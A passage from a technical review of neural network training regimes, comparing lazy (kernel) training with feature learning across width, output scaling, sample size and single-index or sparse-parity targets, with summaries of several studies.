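Geiger and colleagues avoided both by subtracting the initial function from the output and training until the network classified every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Most of their networks had three hidden layers with a smoothed ReLU. The networks learned to sort Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, into two groups of five classes, using 10,000 training images. For each width, they varied the output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude and trained 10 to 20 networks per setting.

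The crossover occurred at α of order one, where the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel. The relative kernel change fell like 1/α above the crossover and grew like α^(−1.3) as α decreased below it. The paper's heuristic argument for three hidden layers gave an exponent of −1.5 for the range below the crossover. The relative kernel changes for different widths fell on one curve when plotted against α. With an output factor of 1/√m, a network of width 10,000 has an α 100 times the crossover value, ignoring constants.

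The variance of the output across seeds fell as 1/m in both regimes. Geiger and colleagues averaged the predictions of 20 networks and found that the test error of the average hardly depended on width. In these experiments, widening a network at fixed α therefore helped mainly by reducing the randomness from its initial weights.

Neither regime was better on every task.

| Network | Data | Lower test error |
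|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | lazy |
| Fully connected | first ten principal components of MNIST | feature learning |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear, best at intermediate α |

The MNIST result appears to contradict Yu and Spiliopoulos, who found that accuracy increased as γ approached 1. The experiments differ in network depth, the number of classes and training images, and how they treat the initial function and the end of training. Geiger and colleagues controlled the last two, so their result is better evidence of how neuron movement affects fully connected networks on these images, though only for small training sets.

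In later work on convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the same group found that the test error fell as the number of training examples to the power −1/2 with feature learning and −1/3 in the lazy regime. At these rates, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10 with feature learning and 4.6 in the lazy regime.

Geiger and colleagues also ran kernel regression with the NTK of an already trained network, and got essentially the same test error as the network. In this case, the change in the kernel accounted for the effect of feature learning on accuracy.

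### Do wide feature-learning networks agree?

If practical networks are close to their feature-learning limit, making them wider should change little. Vyas and colleagues tested this in deep networks with μP, the extension of the mean-field scaling to many layers. In their main experiments, they trained the networks on each example once, or a few times with heavy random alterations. They used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the infinite one.

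| Task | Network | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | residual convolutional network | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes | residual convolutional network | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | four-layer transformer | about 4,000 |

Width here means the number of channels in the convolutional networks and the embedding dimension in the transformer. Wide networks also made similar predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, their features changed during training. The inputs to the last block's neurons started with a Gaussian distribution and ended with a clearly different one, which was nearly the same at all large widths.

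In a smaller experiment, Vyas and colleagues compared the two scalings directly by training convolutional networks of depth four on CIFAR-10, with constants set so that both scalings gave identical training at width 128. Under the NTK scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and had a higher test error, and their kernels aligned less with the target. Under the mean-field scaling, wider networks learned slightly faster, and their curves converged sooner. Widening a network under the NTK scaling reduces both randomness and feature learning.

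The agreement breaks down late in training on the harder tasks, and narrower networks fall behind the common curve sooner. The final training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fit the formula C m^(−β) + D very well, with an exponent β that depends on the task and differs clearly from 1. The leading correction in an expansion around the mean-field limit would give β = 1, so it does not by itself explain these late differences.

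Averaging over seeds does not remove these differences either. On these tasks, an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. Geiger and colleagues saw no such gap, but their networks had completely fitted a small training set, whereas the networks here were still learning from new data. Vyas and colleagues traced a similar gap in a lazy toy model to the kernel's eigenvectors. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

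Repeating the data weakens the agreement further. When the networks made many passes over 200,000 images, their training losses differed even at the largest widths, although their test losses agreed. With 50,000 images and random errors in half the labels, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studies continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence and may forget the earlier ones. Wider networks forgot less on the lazy side of the transition in α and more on the feature-learning side. The paper also simulated the infinite-width limit and found that finite networks approached it from opposite directions on the two sides as width increased.

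### Targets that depend on one direction

The advantage of moving neurons is clearest for single-index targets, which depend only on x·w* for a hidden direction w*. If the d inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the initial input weights have no preferred direction, the fixed kernel has none either. Learning a degree-l component along w* is then as hard as learning one along any other direction, and there must be enough examples to learn the degree-l components along all directions.

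A fixed kernel needs on the order of dˡ examples, and the number of separate terms of degree l in d input variables grows at the same rate. With 100 input variables, there are 100 terms of degree 1, 5,050 of degree 2, 171,700 of degree 3 and 4.4 million of degree 4.

Neurons that move can turn towards w*, which reduces the problem to one dimension. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* finds that the network then needs only on the order of d examples, whatever the degree of the target. The paper studies a network whose output is scaled by 1/m, with input weights of length 1 and output weights that learn 1/ε times as fast as the input weights. In the limit of many neurons and many input variables, the network learns the target one degree at a time, the linear part after a time of order √ε log(1/ε) and degree l after a time of order ε^(1/(2l)). For ε = 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants,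 it learns degrees 2, 3 and 4 after 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 units of time.

None of these times depends on d, whereas a fixed kernel takes a time of order dˡ to learn degree l. The number of examples has a factor of d because stochastic gradient descent needs steps of order 1/d.

This result depends on both the activation and the target:

- The activation function must contain a component of every degree in the target, in the sense of the Hermite expansion. If degree 3 is missing from the activation, the network never learns that part of the target.
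- The target must have a linear part, which means an information exponent of 1.
- Missing higher degrees in the target may also disrupt the order of learning, although the argument for this is heuristic.

The paper proves the sequence of stages in several special cases and supports the general picture with asymptotic calculations and simulations.

For an information exponent p of 4 or more, the guarantee by Glasgow and colleagues does not show that the network needs less data than the kernel. It uses d^(11p) examples, far more than the roughly dᵖ that a kernel needs for a target of degree p.

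For a linear target, the kernel needs only order d examples, so moving the neurons cannot improve the exponent. A fixed kernel may also be adequate when the features are good before training starts. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a new task) is nearly linear in the parameters. For networks trained from random weights, they note that linearized models often greatly overestimate how many examples are needed.

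### A transition in the number of examples

In a finite network, the change from kernel behaviour to feature learning can be abrupt. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added noise until they reach equilibrium. "Mean-field" has a different meaning here, which is that the model replaces the effect of all the other neurons on a given neuron with their average output at finite width. The model allows any γ.

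The target y is a sparse parity of k out of d input signs. Let q be the coefficient of the target in the average output, so that q = 0 means the network has learned nothing and q = 1 means it has learned the target fully. For a neuron with input weights w, let J(w) = E[y σ(w·x)] be its correlation with the target, and let

D(w) = 1 + E[σ(w·x)²]/(κ²m^(2γ)),

where κ² is proportional to the temperature and the output weights initially have variance 1. The model then gives

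q = (1 − q) (m^(1−2γ)/κ²) ⟨J²/D⟩.

The average ⟨·⟩ is over the trained input weights. Their density is the initial Gaussian multiplied by

D^(−1/2) exp[(1 − q)² J²/(2κ⁴m^(2γ)D)]

and normalized. The exponential favours neurons that correlate with the target, while the Gaussian favours small weights with no preferred direction.

At γ = 1/2 and fixed κ, the exponent goes to zero as m grows, so the input weights keep their initial distribution and the model reduces to kernel regression with a penalty. The exponent can still be large at finite width. For κ = 0.05 and q = 0, it is 156 J²/D at width 512 and 0.8 J²/D at width 100,000. At γ = 1, κ² has to shrink like 1/m to keep the exponent of order one. This scaling corresponds to the fixed temperature of mean-field Langevin dynamics.

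In the model, q stays at zero until the number of examples rises above a critical value or the noise falls below a critical level. It then rises abruptly, whereas the fixed kernel improves smoothly. Göring and colleagues tested this with 512 ReLU neurons, d = 35 and k = 4. The trained networks had a transition between 100 and 1,000 examples, although there are 52,360 products of four inputs to choose from. The model roughly predicted where the transition began but greatly underestimated how much the test error fell afterwards.

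The trained weights suggest why. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and these had large weights on the four relevant inputs. Göring and colleagues attribute this to self-reinforcing growth. As the best-aligned neurons reduce the residual, the force on the others weakens and weight decay dominates. The simple model does not capture this because it draws every neuron from the same nearly uniform population.

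Such specialization can also distort a width sweep. If nine neurons out of 512 move by five times their initial length and the others don't move, the mean relative movement is 9%, the median is zero, and the root mean square is 66%. A histogram would show the two groups.

Göring and colleagues correct the model by giving each input its own penalty on the weights attached to it. For a wide network, the penalty on input j is approximately 1/⟨wⱼ²⟩. If the weights on an input start to grow, its penalty falls, so they grow further. The corrected model closely matches the test error of trained networks as the number of examples and the noise vary. It also reproduces a range in which moderate noise lowers the critical number of examples.

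In the limit of unlimited data, the transition occurs in the simple model only if κ² is below order 1/√(dk), and in the corrected model only if κ² is below order 1/√k. For d = 10,000, the corrected model's threshold is about 100 times as large. The proof assumes that the relevant inputs already have slightly larger weights than the others, by an amount that does not shrink as d grows.

The correction suits targets that depend on a few of the original inputs. Göring and colleagues also tested a single-index target, but its hidden direction involved only 2 of 18 inputs. If the direction mixed all the inputs equally, separate penalties would have little to select. With an output factor of 1/√m, the corrected model also keeps changing its features at infinite width, whereas the network it approximates has a fixed kernel. It therefore models finite networks at equilibrium and does not describe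 how the neurons move during training.
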